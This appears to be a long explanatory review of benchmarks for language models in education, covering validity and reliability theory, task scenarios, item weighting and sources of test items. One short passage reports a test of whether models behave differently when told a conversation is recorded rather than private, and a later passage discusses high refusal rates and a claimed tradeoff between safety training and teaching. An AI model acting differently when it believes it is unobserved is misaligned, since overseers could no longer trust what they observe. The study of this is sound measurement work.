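# Benchmarks for language models in education: the teacher and student tasks they test, and how to judge whether their scores are valid

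## What an education benchmark score is meant to show

An education benchmark is a fixed set of teaching or learning tasks with a method for scoring them. Researchers use it to compare large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some tasks ask the model to tutor, grade or write classroom material, while others ask it to answer exam questions. The benchmark's developers usually publish one score per model, often as a ranking, and a school choosing a tutoring tool may have little other information to compare models.

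Suppose a ten-year-old writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, by adding the numerators and then the denominators. A benchmark builder gives this sum to two models and instructs each to reply to the student. One model sends a worked solution that praises the effort, explains that the fractions need a common denominator, turns the sum into 3/6 + 2/6 and gets 5/6. The other sends a rather curt one-line hint, asking whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 the student started with. The wrong sum, the instruction and whatever a scorer needs to mark a reply make up one *item*. The scorer uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, each worth one point in this example.

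| Criterion | Worked solution | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is correct | 1 | 1 |
| The reply addresses the mistake this student made | 0 | 1 |
| The reply leaves the next step to the student | 0 | 1 |
| The tone suits a ten-year-old | 1 | 0 |

A teacher can award these points, or a *judge* can, meaning another language model that scores the replies. A model's *score* on the whole benchmark is typically its average over hundreds or thousands of items. On this item, the hint gets 3 points and the worked solution gets 2. If the two middle criteria were replaced with "the explanation is complete" and "the explanation is clear", the worked solution would get 4 points and the hint 1, though neither reply had changed. The two rubrics are meant to measure different abilities. The ability that a score should reflect is called its *construct*.

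### From exam questions to tests of teaching

For some years, most of the available tests had the model answer exam questions. *Large Language Models for Education* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the public datasets and placed most of them in four groups: question solving, error correction (grammar in foreign-language writing, bugs in beginners' programs), question generation and automatic grading. A large share were for question solving, much of it school mathematics. The survey left out hints for confused students, like the one in the fraction example, as well as the creation of teaching materials and personalised content, because Wang and colleagues found no public datasets for them.

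In 2022 Anaïs Tack and Chris Piech published the AI Teacher Test, which measured the teaching ability of two models, Blender and GPT-3, in educational dialogues. According to *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (2023), the test was meant to find out whether such models are good teachers, capable of replying to a student. Tack and colleagues followed it in 2023 with a shared task, a competition in which research teams all worked on generating teachers' replies.

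Since 2025 the tests have covered a wider range of tasks. *MathTutorBench* (2025) measures open-ended tutoring in mathematics, and EduBench spreads its items over many classroom scenarios. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, divide the education benchmarks they found into tests of content knowledge and tests of teaching, and report that the latter are now more common. One of the teaching tests reuses the pedagogy exams that teachers take in Chile. Wang and colleagues found a different balance in their 2024 survey, probably because they also counted general mathematics and science datasets not designed for schools.

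### Validity belongs to a use

People who write tests for students faced the problem of the two rubrics long ago. Older textbooks addressed it by dividing validity into three kinds. A test had content validity if its questions sampled the subject fairly, criterion validity if its scores agreed with a trusted outside measure, and construct validity if its scores behaved as a theory of the underlying ability predicted. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, called this view "fragmented and incomplete". He argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people take on them, rather than of the test itself.

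The same idea runs through *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that the American professional bodies AERA, APA and NCME have published together since 1966. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use, and it rejects the phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Developers must provide evidence for the uses they intend, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose must provide evidence for that use. For example, a school that takes a benchmark of single replies as proof that a model can tutor for a whole term is making a new claim and must provide the evidence for it.

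Evidence can support one use of a test much better than another. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, use the prostate-specific antigen blood test as an example. The test gives consistent results and tracks prostate cancer closely, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, the follow-up biopsies cause harm, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. It remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

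Some theorists object to the 2014 definition of validity. On the correspondence account, validity belongs to the instrument. For example, a thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury, regardless of how anyone uses the reading. Others complain that the definition combines what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition because test designers start from a context of use, so those who check the test should too. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) keeps meaning and use in one framework but requires separate evidence for each. A score's meaning can therefore be well supported even when a particular use of it is not justified. Kane's position seems the workable one for benchmarks. There is no agreed causal account of what "tutoring ability" inside a language model would be, but the uses are concrete: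 picking a model, releasing a product, or letting students work with it unsupervised.

Messick named two ways for a score to go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow, as when a tutoring benchmark contains only polite students who make one mistake at a time. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something outside the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some takers, as heavy reading does in a science exam, or too easy, as when they already know a reading passage well. A benchmark may be too easy for language models because they saw the items in training or because they write fluent, warm, teacherly prose about almost anything. Whether fluency is irrelevant depends on the construct. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematics, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of what a test of broader mathematical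 competence should measure. Clear wording is part of good teaching, so a benchmark's builder has to state how much of the score it should account for and then check how much it does.

Evidence for a reading of the scores comes from several places.

- Content: whether the items and criteria cover the construct. Schroeder and colleagues had a language model write science questions to match the main American school standards, and kept only those that three judges all accepted as accurate and on standard. A former science teacher then reviewed items and still found the match imperfect.
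- The scoring process: whether scorers apply the criteria they have and ignore the rest. Examiners who mark the content of an essay should not react to the handwriting, and a judge should not react to length or cheerfulness.
- Relations to other measures: whether scores rise and fall with other measures of the same ability, and less so with measures of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to fifty-six benchmarks. If tutoring scores followed general writing scores closely and teachers' ratings hardly at all, the word "tutoring" would be in doubt.
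- Consequences: what happens once people act on the scores. Developers who train towards the rubric in the fraction example might end up with a tutor that never gives a straight answer, even to a student who needs one.

### Reliability

Scores can be consistent and still mislead. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes *reliability* as the consistency of scores "over replications of a measurement procedure". If a judge gives a point to every reply that opens with praise, and does so every time, the scores will be reliable but wrong. An error in the answer key likewise makes scores less valid without making them less reliable.

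A score must be reliable for conclusions drawn from it to be valid. If a model's score swings from one run to the next, it supports no conclusion about the model. Depending on the claim, testing reliability could mean repeating the same item, rewording it, using a different scorer, or using a new set of similar items. The same language model can also answer the same question differently each time, which is partly why Schroeder and colleagues put every question to every model three times. Reliability therefore applies to the model's behaviour as well as its score. A tutor that gives a good hint on two tries out of three is unreliable, but its average score won't show this.

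Reliability and realism often conflict. Multiple-choice questions about fractions give more consistent scores than open-ended replies to a confused child, but they are less like what a tutor does. Later sections cover the statistics of agreement between scorers.

### The four inferences

Kane's method is to write out every step from a test performance to the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and then to test the weakest one. Cook and Hatala list the steps as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane offered these as examples, as *The interpretation-use argument* notes, and advised choosing steps that suit how the score will be used. For education benchmarks, the conclusion that matters is about students, so the steps here are as follows.

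- Scoring: from the score to the quality of the replies on these items. The 3 for the hint is right only if the rubric picks out what makes a reply good and the scorer applied it properly.
- Generalization: from these items to similar tasks. A model that handles this fraction sum should handle other sums, other mistakes and other wordings.
- Extrapolation: from the test to behaviour in a real class, where students type half-sentences, ask for the answer and lose interest.
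- Learning: from good behaviour in class to students who do better later, on a test they take without the model.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write each step as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They spell out the assumptions most fully for generalization. The score on a benchmark with *n* items is the average (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n. It estimates the model's average over the whole population of such tasks if the model has not been fitted to the items, the items are independent draws from that population, and there are enough of them. Even with 100 pass-or-fail items, a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four percentage points, which leaves a margin of about eight points either way.

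Extrapolation has no such formula, and the best-studied case comes from outside education. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from new pictures collected in the same way. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about how good any model is. If education benchmarks behave the same way, their scores would be much more useful for choosing between two AI tutors than for deciding whether the better one is good enough to use.

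A claim that a model helps students learn goes furthest beyond its benchmark score and needs a different kind of evidence. Cook and Hatala observe that educators rarely care how trainees perform in a simulator for its own sake, and the same applies to how a model performs on a benchmark. Students may ignore a model's hints even when the hints are good.

### How often builders make the case

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far builders of language-model benchmarks argue for such steps. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, screening by a language model narrowed them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers coded each paper for the ability it set out to measure, the task, the scoring method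 and the claims. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

Of the 445 papers, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Many builders therefore assume the generalization step in the chain above without evidence, and most do the same for extrapolation.

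The review covers benchmarks of every sort, but it acknowledges missing those published in specialised venues or released by companies. Education benchmarks often appear in such places. The AI Teacher Test, for example, was published at a conference on educational data mining. The percentages therefore describe practice in the wider field, from which education researchers borrow most of their methods, and they could be better or worse for education benchmarks.

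Bean and colleagues turn their findings into an eight-part checklist. They ask builders to define the ability precisely, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole range of tasks. Builders who reuse older data should report its weaknesses. Builders should also test whether models have already seen the items, hold some items back, give uncertainty estimates, study the kinds of errors models make, and justify each link from the ability to the task to the score. The checklist works just as well for judging a finished benchmark, and a benchmark that skips a part may still be valid if the builder explains why.

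As a demonstration, they apply it to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. They judge the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on problems of that kind, but find the case for validity weaker when its scores are taken as evidence of general logical reasoning. They also note that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same type, a likely sign that the original questions had leaked into training data. GSM8K is scored on the final number. Scored that way, any model that answered 5/6 to the 1/2 + 1/3 sum would pass, and the result would not show what the model would say to the child who wrote 2/5.

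## Choosing tasks by user role and school stage

Students and teachers may ask a language model for different kinds of help with the same problem, such as 1/2 + 1/3. A student may want the answer or an explanation of why 2/5 is wrong. A teacher may want the model to mark an answer of 2/5 or write ten similar problems for homework. Each request calls for a different reply, so benchmark builders have to decide which requests to include before writing any items. They commonly sort requests by the user's role (student or teacher) and by school stage.

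### EduBench's nine scenarios

*EduBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 18,821 items into types of task called scenarios, five of which serve students. In problem solving, the model answers a question from a school or university subject. In error correction, it receives a question with a student's wrong answer, corrects the answer and explains the mistake. In idea provision, it suggests an approach without giving the finished answer. In personalised learning support, it recommends a learning path based on a student's profile. In emotional support, it reads a conversation with a student, identifies a state such as exam anxiety, and offers comfort and advice.

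The four scenarios for teachers are generating questions, grading automatically (with a score, reasons and feedback), creating teaching material such as lesson plans, and personalising content. Personalised content is either exercises for a student whose description is given or several versions of a lesson for students at different levels.

Each item also has labels for school stage (from primary school to postgraduate study), subject, difficulty, question type and language (Chinese or English). Some scenarios use fewer labels, and emotional support has an anxiety level in place of subject and difficulty. Xu and colleagues call each combination of labels a context. They count over 4,000 contexts, with fewer than five items each on average. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence about error correction in general than about error correction in primary-school chemistry.

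A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10 on a selection from twelve criteria, which fall into three groups of four:

- Fit to the scenario: following the instruction, role and tone, staying on topic, and using the details of the situation.
- Accuracy: basic facts, subject knowledge, sound reasoning, and finding and correcting errors.
- Teaching: clarity, motivation and guidance, personalisation, and higher-order thinking.

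The table gives the number of criteria from each group that apply to each scenario.

| Role | Scenario | Items | Fit | Accuracy | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Problem solving | 2,634 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Student | Error correction | 1,970 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Student | Idea provision | 2,692 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Student | Personalised learning support | 909 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Student | Emotional support | 2,418 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
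| Teacher | Question generation | 2,696 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher | Automatic grading | 2,004 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Teacher | Teaching material | 2,671 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Teacher | Personalised content | 827 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing criteria by scenario makes sense, since an anxious student needs something other than rigorous reasoning, but the choice also determines what a high score can mean. Problem solving has no teaching criteria, so the full worked solution to 1/2 + 1/3 would score well and the one-line hint would score badly. Personalised content has no accuracy criteria, so a worksheet with a wrong answer loses marks only if the judge counts the mistake as a failure to complete the task.

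Two criteria conflict in the error correction task. The prompt instructs the model to give the corrected answer, and the model earns marks under one criterion for following instructions. But under the criterion for motivation and guidance, the top marks are reserved for replies that guide the student "instead of simply giving answers".

Xu and colleagues compared five models on only 198 of the items, 22 per scenario. Their one human rater ranked DeepSeek R1 first in eight scenarios but fourth in problem solving, which gives some support for reporting scores separately for each scenario.

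### Other ways of dividing the field

Several benchmarks sort tasks by the kind of thinking involved, usually starting from Bloom's taxonomy, which orders learning goals from remembering to creating. *EduEval* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts it into six levels (memory, understanding, application, reasoning, creativity and ethics) for 24 tasks and 11,150 items from Chinese primary and secondary schools. The application level groups solving exam problems with scoring real student essays and classifying exchanges in classroom transcripts, which are very different jobs. Spark-X1, which ranked first overall among the 14 models tested, solved 95.4% of the primary-school problems but classified only 27.8% of the classroom exchanges correctly. It also had the largest essay-scoring error of any model, 43.2 against 9.0 for GPT-4o, so the overall ranking would be a poor guide for a school choosing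 a model to mark essays.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *K-12EduBench*, turn Bloom's levels into a question for the model. It reads an exam question and names the level of thinking that the question is meant to exercise, and Ye and colleagues compare its choice with an expert label. They call this ability educational goal cognition. It matters because a tutor who takes a reasoning exercise for a recall exercise will help in the wrong way. Models often chose too high a level when the wording of a question sounded demanding. The benchmark has 3,259 questions in nine school subjects, and it also tests knowledge and step-by-step problem solving. For knowledge, Ye and colleagues replace the percentage of correct answers with an estimate of ability, θ, from item response theory, a statistical method common in school testing:

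P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer correctly. Unlike a plain percentage, the estimate accounts for some questions being harder than others.

Chinese researchers often separate knowledge from *cultivation*, meaning the development of students' character, thinking, social skills and emotional health. *OmniEduBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 18,121 knowledge questions, from primary school to professional exams, and 6,481 cultivation questions. Most of the cultivation questions are multiple choice, so they test whether a model recognises a supportive reply, not whether it would write one. Among eleven models, Gemini-2.5 Pro scored highest on knowledge (62.8%) and QwQ scored highest on cultivation (70.3%).

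Those percentages are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues made the benchmark hard by having QwQ-32B and a larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempt 657,000 candidate questions and keeping only those that both got wrong. Yet QwQ-32B later answered 53.9% of the remaining knowledge questions correctly. Either its answers vary a lot from one run to the next, or the questions, answer keys or settings changed between the filter and the final test.

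*OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tests knowledge, skill and attitude, a division taken from educational assessment. The knowledge part has 2,304 multiple-choice questions about school subjects and about teaching. The skill part has 122,425 tasks in six areas (teaching, learning, assessment, counselling, research and administration), with eleven roles such as tutor, evaluator and administrative assistant. Of seven models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest on subject knowledge (66.3%) but had the highest skill average (8.82 out of 10). This supports keeping the parts separate, although the skill averages ranged only from 8.24 to 8.82.

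The attitude part has only 14 items. In two of them, Lee and colleagues compare how a model behaves when told that a conversation is recorded and when told that it is private. Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-3-Pro were the least consistent. Lee and colleagues ran each condition 100 times, which gives a good idea of how stable a model is in those two situations but not of how it behaves in others.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its benchmark, EduAgentBench, on the work that teachers do. The benchmark has 50 tasks in teaching judgement, 40 conversations with a simulated student, and 60 jobs inside a mock course system modelled on Canvas, the software many universities use for grades, quizzes and messages. In one job, the model has to find the weak topics in 120 past attempts at an economics exam, revise an assigned set of slides, write a follow-up quiz and inform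 the class. GLM-5.1 wrote plausible material but failed because it left the assigned slides unchanged.

Models that can pick the right teaching decision from a written description often fail to carry one out. Across eleven models, the pass rates were 89.6% for judgement, 35.7% for tutoring and 32.7% for course work. Each part has its own pass mark, so these rates are hard to compare, but average partial credit was also lower for tutoring (0.64) and course work (0.70) than for judgement (0.96).

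*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in four modules. General Capability (894 items) covers knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Safety and Trustworthiness (1,000 items) covers refusing harmful requests, steering students to something better, and answering harmless questions that look sensitive. Basic Education (45 items) has the model explain a topic, write questions, plan a lesson across subjects, and tutor a simulated student over several turns. High-Level Cultivation (1,000 items) is half multiple-choice questions that test judgement in classroom situations and half open-ended writing, such as feedback on a student's work.

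| Benchmark | Role of the model | School stage | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EduBench, Xu and colleagues | Helper to students or teachers | Primary to postgraduate | Nine scenarios | Judge, 3 to 8 criteria per scenario |
| EduEval, Ma and colleagues | Exam taker, essay marker, lesson writer | Primary to senior secondary | 24 tasks at six levels of thinking | Answer key, word overlap, distance from teachers' marks, judge |
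| K-12EduBench, Ye and colleagues | Exam taker, analyst of exam questions | School years | Knowledge, problem solving, educational goals | Ability estimate, judge, expert labels |
| OmniEduBench, Zhang and colleagues | Exam taker, adviser on student development | Primary to professional exams | Knowledge and cultivation | Answer key, judge for short answers |
| OpenLearnLM, Lee and colleagues | Eleven roles | Early childhood to university, by its description | Knowledge, skill, attitude | Answer key, judge |
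| EduAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | Tutor, course assistant | Not part of the scheme | Judgement, tutoring, course work | Checks on the final state of the course, judge |
| ELBench, Jiang and colleagues | Exam taker, tutor, lesson planner | Not part of the scheme | Four modules | Answer key, rules, judge |

### How much each item counts

Jiang and colleagues treat the four module scores as their main result, but they also publish an overall score, the plain average of the four. An item in a module of *n* items therefore has a weight of 1/(4*n*) in the overall score. Each of the 45 Basic Education items has a weight of 1/180, while each item in the 1,000-item safety module has a weight of 1/4,000, so a Basic Education item counts about 22 times as much as a safety item.

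An alternative is to weight every item equally. The 45 teaching items would then make up 1.5% of the overall score, which is far too little for a benchmark of teaching. The last column below applies this weighting to the published module scores.

| Model | Safety | Basic Education | Overall, modules equal | Overall, items equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 83.1 |
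| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.2 | 94.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 83.0 | 89.7 | 83.2 | 81.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 78.5 | 92.7 | 83.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 94.4 | 83.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 81.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.5 | 79.2 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 87.6 | 87.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 78.0 | 87.5 | 76.4 | 72.9 |

GLM-5.1 rises from seventh to second, and Gemini-3.5-Flash drops from second to sixth. Each weighting implies a judgment about how much teaching matters compared with safety or mathematics. A school that cares only about Basic Education and Cultivation could average those two modules, which would move DeepSeek-V4-Flash from first to sixth. Chen and colleagues also weight their three parts equally, but the parts have 50, 40 and 60 tasks, so a task counts at most 1.5 times as much as any other.

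Small modules also make the total score sensitive to single items. In ELBench, getting full marks instead of none on one teaching item raises a model's overall score by 0.56 points, and the top six models are all within 0.6 points of each other. To test whether such gaps are meaningful, Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 10,000 times on random redraws of the items. No neighbouring pair among the top six kept the same order in 95% of the redraws, so the six are effectively tied. The two InnoSpark models, trained specially for education, were clearly behind.

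### What nine models can support

In ELBench, models with higher Safety scores tended to score lower on Basic Education. The correlation was r = −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training a model to refuse makes it less open, and that openness helps in practical teaching.

Another explanation is that much of the correlation may come from a difference between the American developers and the others. The three American models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) declined only 39.5% to 50.4% of the requests that the benchmark marks for refusal, while three of the four general-purpose Chinese models declined at least 94.7%. This gap was much larger for topics that are sensitive under Chinese norms, such as state governance, than for material harmful anywhere. The American models also took the top three places in Basic Education. The correlation among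 the other six models, calculated from the published scores, is only about −0.57. Jiang and colleagues found that r stays between −0.88 and −0.79 when they leave out any one model, but this check always includes at least two of the American models.

Nine models are also very few for a claim about models in general. Even if they were independent, the usual 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.96 to −0.37, and they are not, since two come from DeepSeek and two are versions of InnoSpark. The results support comparisons among these nine models on these items, including the finding that the module scores differ far more than the totals, but they do not establish that safety and good teaching conflict.

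The same caution applies to specialised models. The two InnoSpark models came sixth and seventh in Basic Education and took the last two places in Cultivation. But one is a safety-trained variant of the other, so this is close to a single test of specialisation. By contrast, Ye and colleagues tested 23 mostly older models and found that those optimised for education generally did better, although a small one, EduChat-SFT-13B, came last. The two benchmarks reward different things, and general models have improved in the meantime. Jiang and colleagues believe that general models overtook the specialised ones within months through ordinary updates.

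Jiang and colleagues also analysed how ten models, one more than in the main ranking, answered the 500 multiple-choice judgement items in the Cultivation module. All ten chose the expert's answer on 140 items, and none did on 87. On 105 items, at least eight models picked the same wrong option. In one of these items, the stated goal is to teach responsibility, and the expert's answer tells a student that standing by while a classmate is bullied is itself wrong. All ten models instead chose a gentler answer that prompts the student to consider the other person's perspective.

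Jiang and colleagues trace 58 of the 105 shared errors to a preference for replies that are softer, longer or contain more questions than the goal requires. In the other 47, models mostly matched words in the scenario to words in the options. Models from several developers made the same choice, which is good evidence of a shared habit. However, the answer key allows only one right option per item, and experienced teachers might disagree with some of those, so the habit may not always be a mistake.

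### Work that benchmarks rarely test

In most of these benchmarks, the model deals with one student or one request at a time. Teachers spend much of their day with a whole class, deciding when to move on, whom to call on, and what to do when half the students don't understand. Chen and colleagues list classroom management and long-term curriculum planning among the gaps in their own benchmark. EduEval includes classroom transcripts, but the model only classifies them. None of the schemes above has group work as a main category. These omissions may hide a weakness in the models. On an ELBench item about empathy, the expert's answer was a whole-class discussion, but nine of ten models chose to reassure one student in private.

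Young children also get little attention. Lee and colleagues describe the subject knowledge in OpenLearnLM as running from early childhood to higher education, but all 918 subject items come from C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection that starts at middle school, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In practice, a five-year-old who cannot yet read or type cannot use a text-based tutor.

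The main resource for special educational needs is a set of 223 questions in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper that also supplied most of OpenLearnLM's questions about teaching. The 223 questions test what a model knows about special education, not whether it would adapt a fractions lesson for a dyslexic student or notice that the student needed the change.

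Choosing what a student should learn next is an everyday decision that is usually hard to score. EduBench asks for learning paths, but the judge has no answer key. Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, built one. They start from a list of tasks, *Q*, and a record of which tasks depend on which. A set of mastered tasks, *K*, is possible only if it includes the prerequisites of everything in it. The correct next steps are then

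{q ∈ Q, q ∉ K : K ∪ {q} is also possible}

Suppose students need to master finding equivalent fractions and adding fractions with the same denominator before they can add fractions with different denominators. A student who has mastered only equivalent fractions is ready for same-denominator sums, but not yet for 1/2 + 1/3. A model passes if it lists every task the student is ready for and no others.

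Steiner and Hochweber tested six models on four small topics from linear functions, as taught in Swiss secondary schools. They covered all 50 possible states of knowledge with four versions of the prompt and two orderings of the task list, for 2,400 responses in total. Given only descriptions of the tasks, models got the exact set of tasks right 61.3% of the time. Telling them to work out the prerequisites first raised accuracy only to 62.8%, and on the topic of slope it lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 25.8%. Supplying the prerequisites raised overall accuracy to 96.3%, and listing every possible state of knowledge raised it to 98.2%.

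The ranking of the models also depended on the prompt. Claude Fable 5 was first when given only descriptions (76%) and fourth when given the prerequisites (98%). A developer who has a list of prerequisites does not need a language model for this step, because a short program can compute the answer exactly. Without such a list, the best models still made frequent mistakes, at least on these topics. The score measures only whether a model can tell which tasks a student is ready for, not whether it can pick the one that would teach the most.

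### What a role label leaves out

A label such as "student, primary school, mathematics" helps a benchmark builder count items, but the prompt may not include it. In EduBench's problem-solving scenario, the prompt contains the question and an instruction to answer it, but doesn't mention a student or an age. The prompt for teaching material gives a topic but no school stage, although one of the criteria is whether the tone suits the learners. Unless the question or topic reveals the audience, the model has to guess it.

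Even when the user's role and school stage are given, the situation can vary widely. Two students of the same age may ask about 1/2 + 1/3, one while practising and the other while copying graded homework. Chen and colleagues point out that a hint can help early in a conversation but do harm after a student has failed several times. A benchmark builder can therefore state in each item the child's age, what the child has already tried, and whether the work counts towards a grade. Each item's rubric could then treat a full worked solution as the wrong reply to a first attempt but the right one after three failed hints.

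## Collecting the test items

Benchmark builders take test items from language models, schools, exams, teachers and published research, and each source tends to have its own weakness. If a builder wants a hundred wrong answers to fraction sums like 1/2 + 1/3, a language model can invent them within minutes. A school could supply answers from real homework, but someone would have to get permission, remove the names and type up the handwriting.

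### Items written by a model

GPT-4o wrote all of EduBench's items from templates that Xu and colleagues filled in with details such as a subject, a school stage and a question type. For error correction, it made up both the question and the student's wrong answer. For emotional support, it was given a level of anxiety and wrote the whole conversation with the student. Generating the items let Xu and colleagues cover many contexts, but they acknowledge that the requests may not reflect what real users want.

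The typical fault is a prompt that no student would type. EduBench's error correction prompt includes "You are providing error correction services for students' answers". A child would be more likely to type "is it 2/5?? idk". To detect this fault, a reader can check twenty items for the signs that *BEAGLE* (2026) uses to rate students' self-talk. Fragments, self-corrections and expressions of doubt suggest a real student, and formal, complete sentences suggest a model.

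Making the wording messier may not be enough, because models also make different mistakes from students. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 real answers to 14 high-school exam problems. They then had models of varying strength play a student and write 224 answers to the same problems, and human experts marked both sets. Gemini 3 Pro, used as a judge, gave the expert's exact mark to 67.6% of the model-written answers but only 37.7% of the real ones. The other three judges also did better on the model-written answers.

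The real answers could be marked with some consistency, since a second human marker agreed exactly with the first on 82% of a sample of 50. Only the real answers went through handwriting recognition, which may explain some of the gap, although Mao and colleagues corrected its output. They also found that the students' errors were more varied than the models', and that changing the style of the text did not close the gap. A grading benchmark built on invented answers would therefore probably make models look better at marking than they are.

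### Exam questions, teachers' items and edited drafts

Questions from student exams are usually better written than those by crowdworkers or language models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, four of them made from student exams. Language models checked up to 1,000 questions from each against 19 rules that educators use, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones. The exam questions broke fewer rules, but more of them were already on the web, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites, so a model may have been trained on the answers.

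Exams also follow one country's curriculum, which a reader can identify by looking up the exam board or school system the questions come from. A model that does well on Chinese middle-school papers may still explain fractions in a different order from the one a Swiss class follows.

Teachers who write new items avoid the leak, at least until publication, and can draw on mistakes from their own classes. But the students in their items are often too cooperative. In MathDial, a widely used set of maths tutoring conversations, human teachers wrote the tutor's side while a language model played the student. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that teachers find such simulated students overly attentive and emotionally flat. A reader can check a sample for students who refuse, change the subject or demand the answer. If there are none, the benchmark tests only the easier part of tutoring. The fault can also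 spread to benchmarks that reuse the same data, as MathTutorBench does with MathDial's conversations (*EduEVAL-DB*, 2026).

Some benchmark builders have a model draft questions and experts correct them. Among the sets that did not come from exams, Balepur and colleagues found the fewest writing flaws in one that experts wrote with help from models. Relying on a model for part of a question is riskier. Models wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the popular benchmark MMLU, and the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. For one question with the answer "zero", a model had added the option "does not change", which means the same thing. To find such questions, a reader can answer a sample without the key and mark every option that seems defensible. A fraction question that offers both 5/6 and 10/12 would fail this check.

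### Case studies and transcripts

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) turns 300 case-study papers from education research into 923 tutoring conversations. Its builders searched ERIC, the US Department of Education's research database, for papers on students with learning or behavioural problems. Gemini models extracted what each student did, what the teacher tried and whether it helped, then wrote six-turn conversations that end at the difficult moment. A tested model's reply passes if it matches at least one approach that worked in the original case.

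In one case, a girl refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The case supports checking the work with her so that she knows it is accurate. All 11 models tested instead reassured her that mistakes are fine, and all failed. A reply that would have helped her in another way also fails if the paper does not mention that approach. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55.8% of the items overall.

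A model still writes the student's words. Twelve university students compared a sample of the material with the source papers, and one complained that the lines read like "separate monologues". The cases also come mostly from a few countries. *TutorCaseBench* reports that 58.9% of its 518 student profiles come from the United States and two (0.4%) from Africa. If a benchmark doesn't report this, a reader can check where its source studies took place.

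Transcripts of real lessons preserve details that invented conversations tend to miss. *TeachLM* (2025) compared models with human tutors in recorded sessions and found that the tutors spoke about 72 words before letting the student reply, while most models produced 150 to 300. But a transcript records only what the tutor said, which may not have been the best reply, so the benchmark's builders still have to decide how to score other replies. Privacy also limits what researchers can publish. The most common problem is that the transcripts in a benchmark often come from lessons that went well, so readers should check how the builders chose them and how many they left out.

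### How real students respond to scaffolding

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), Neagu, Wong and colleagues at Imperial College London measured how much benchmark students differ from real ones. They analysed nine datasets, four from tutoring benchmarks and five from chatbots that students used. The reported total is 9,490 chats, but the counts for each dataset add up to 9,098. They used GPT-5-mini to score each exchange on two measures.

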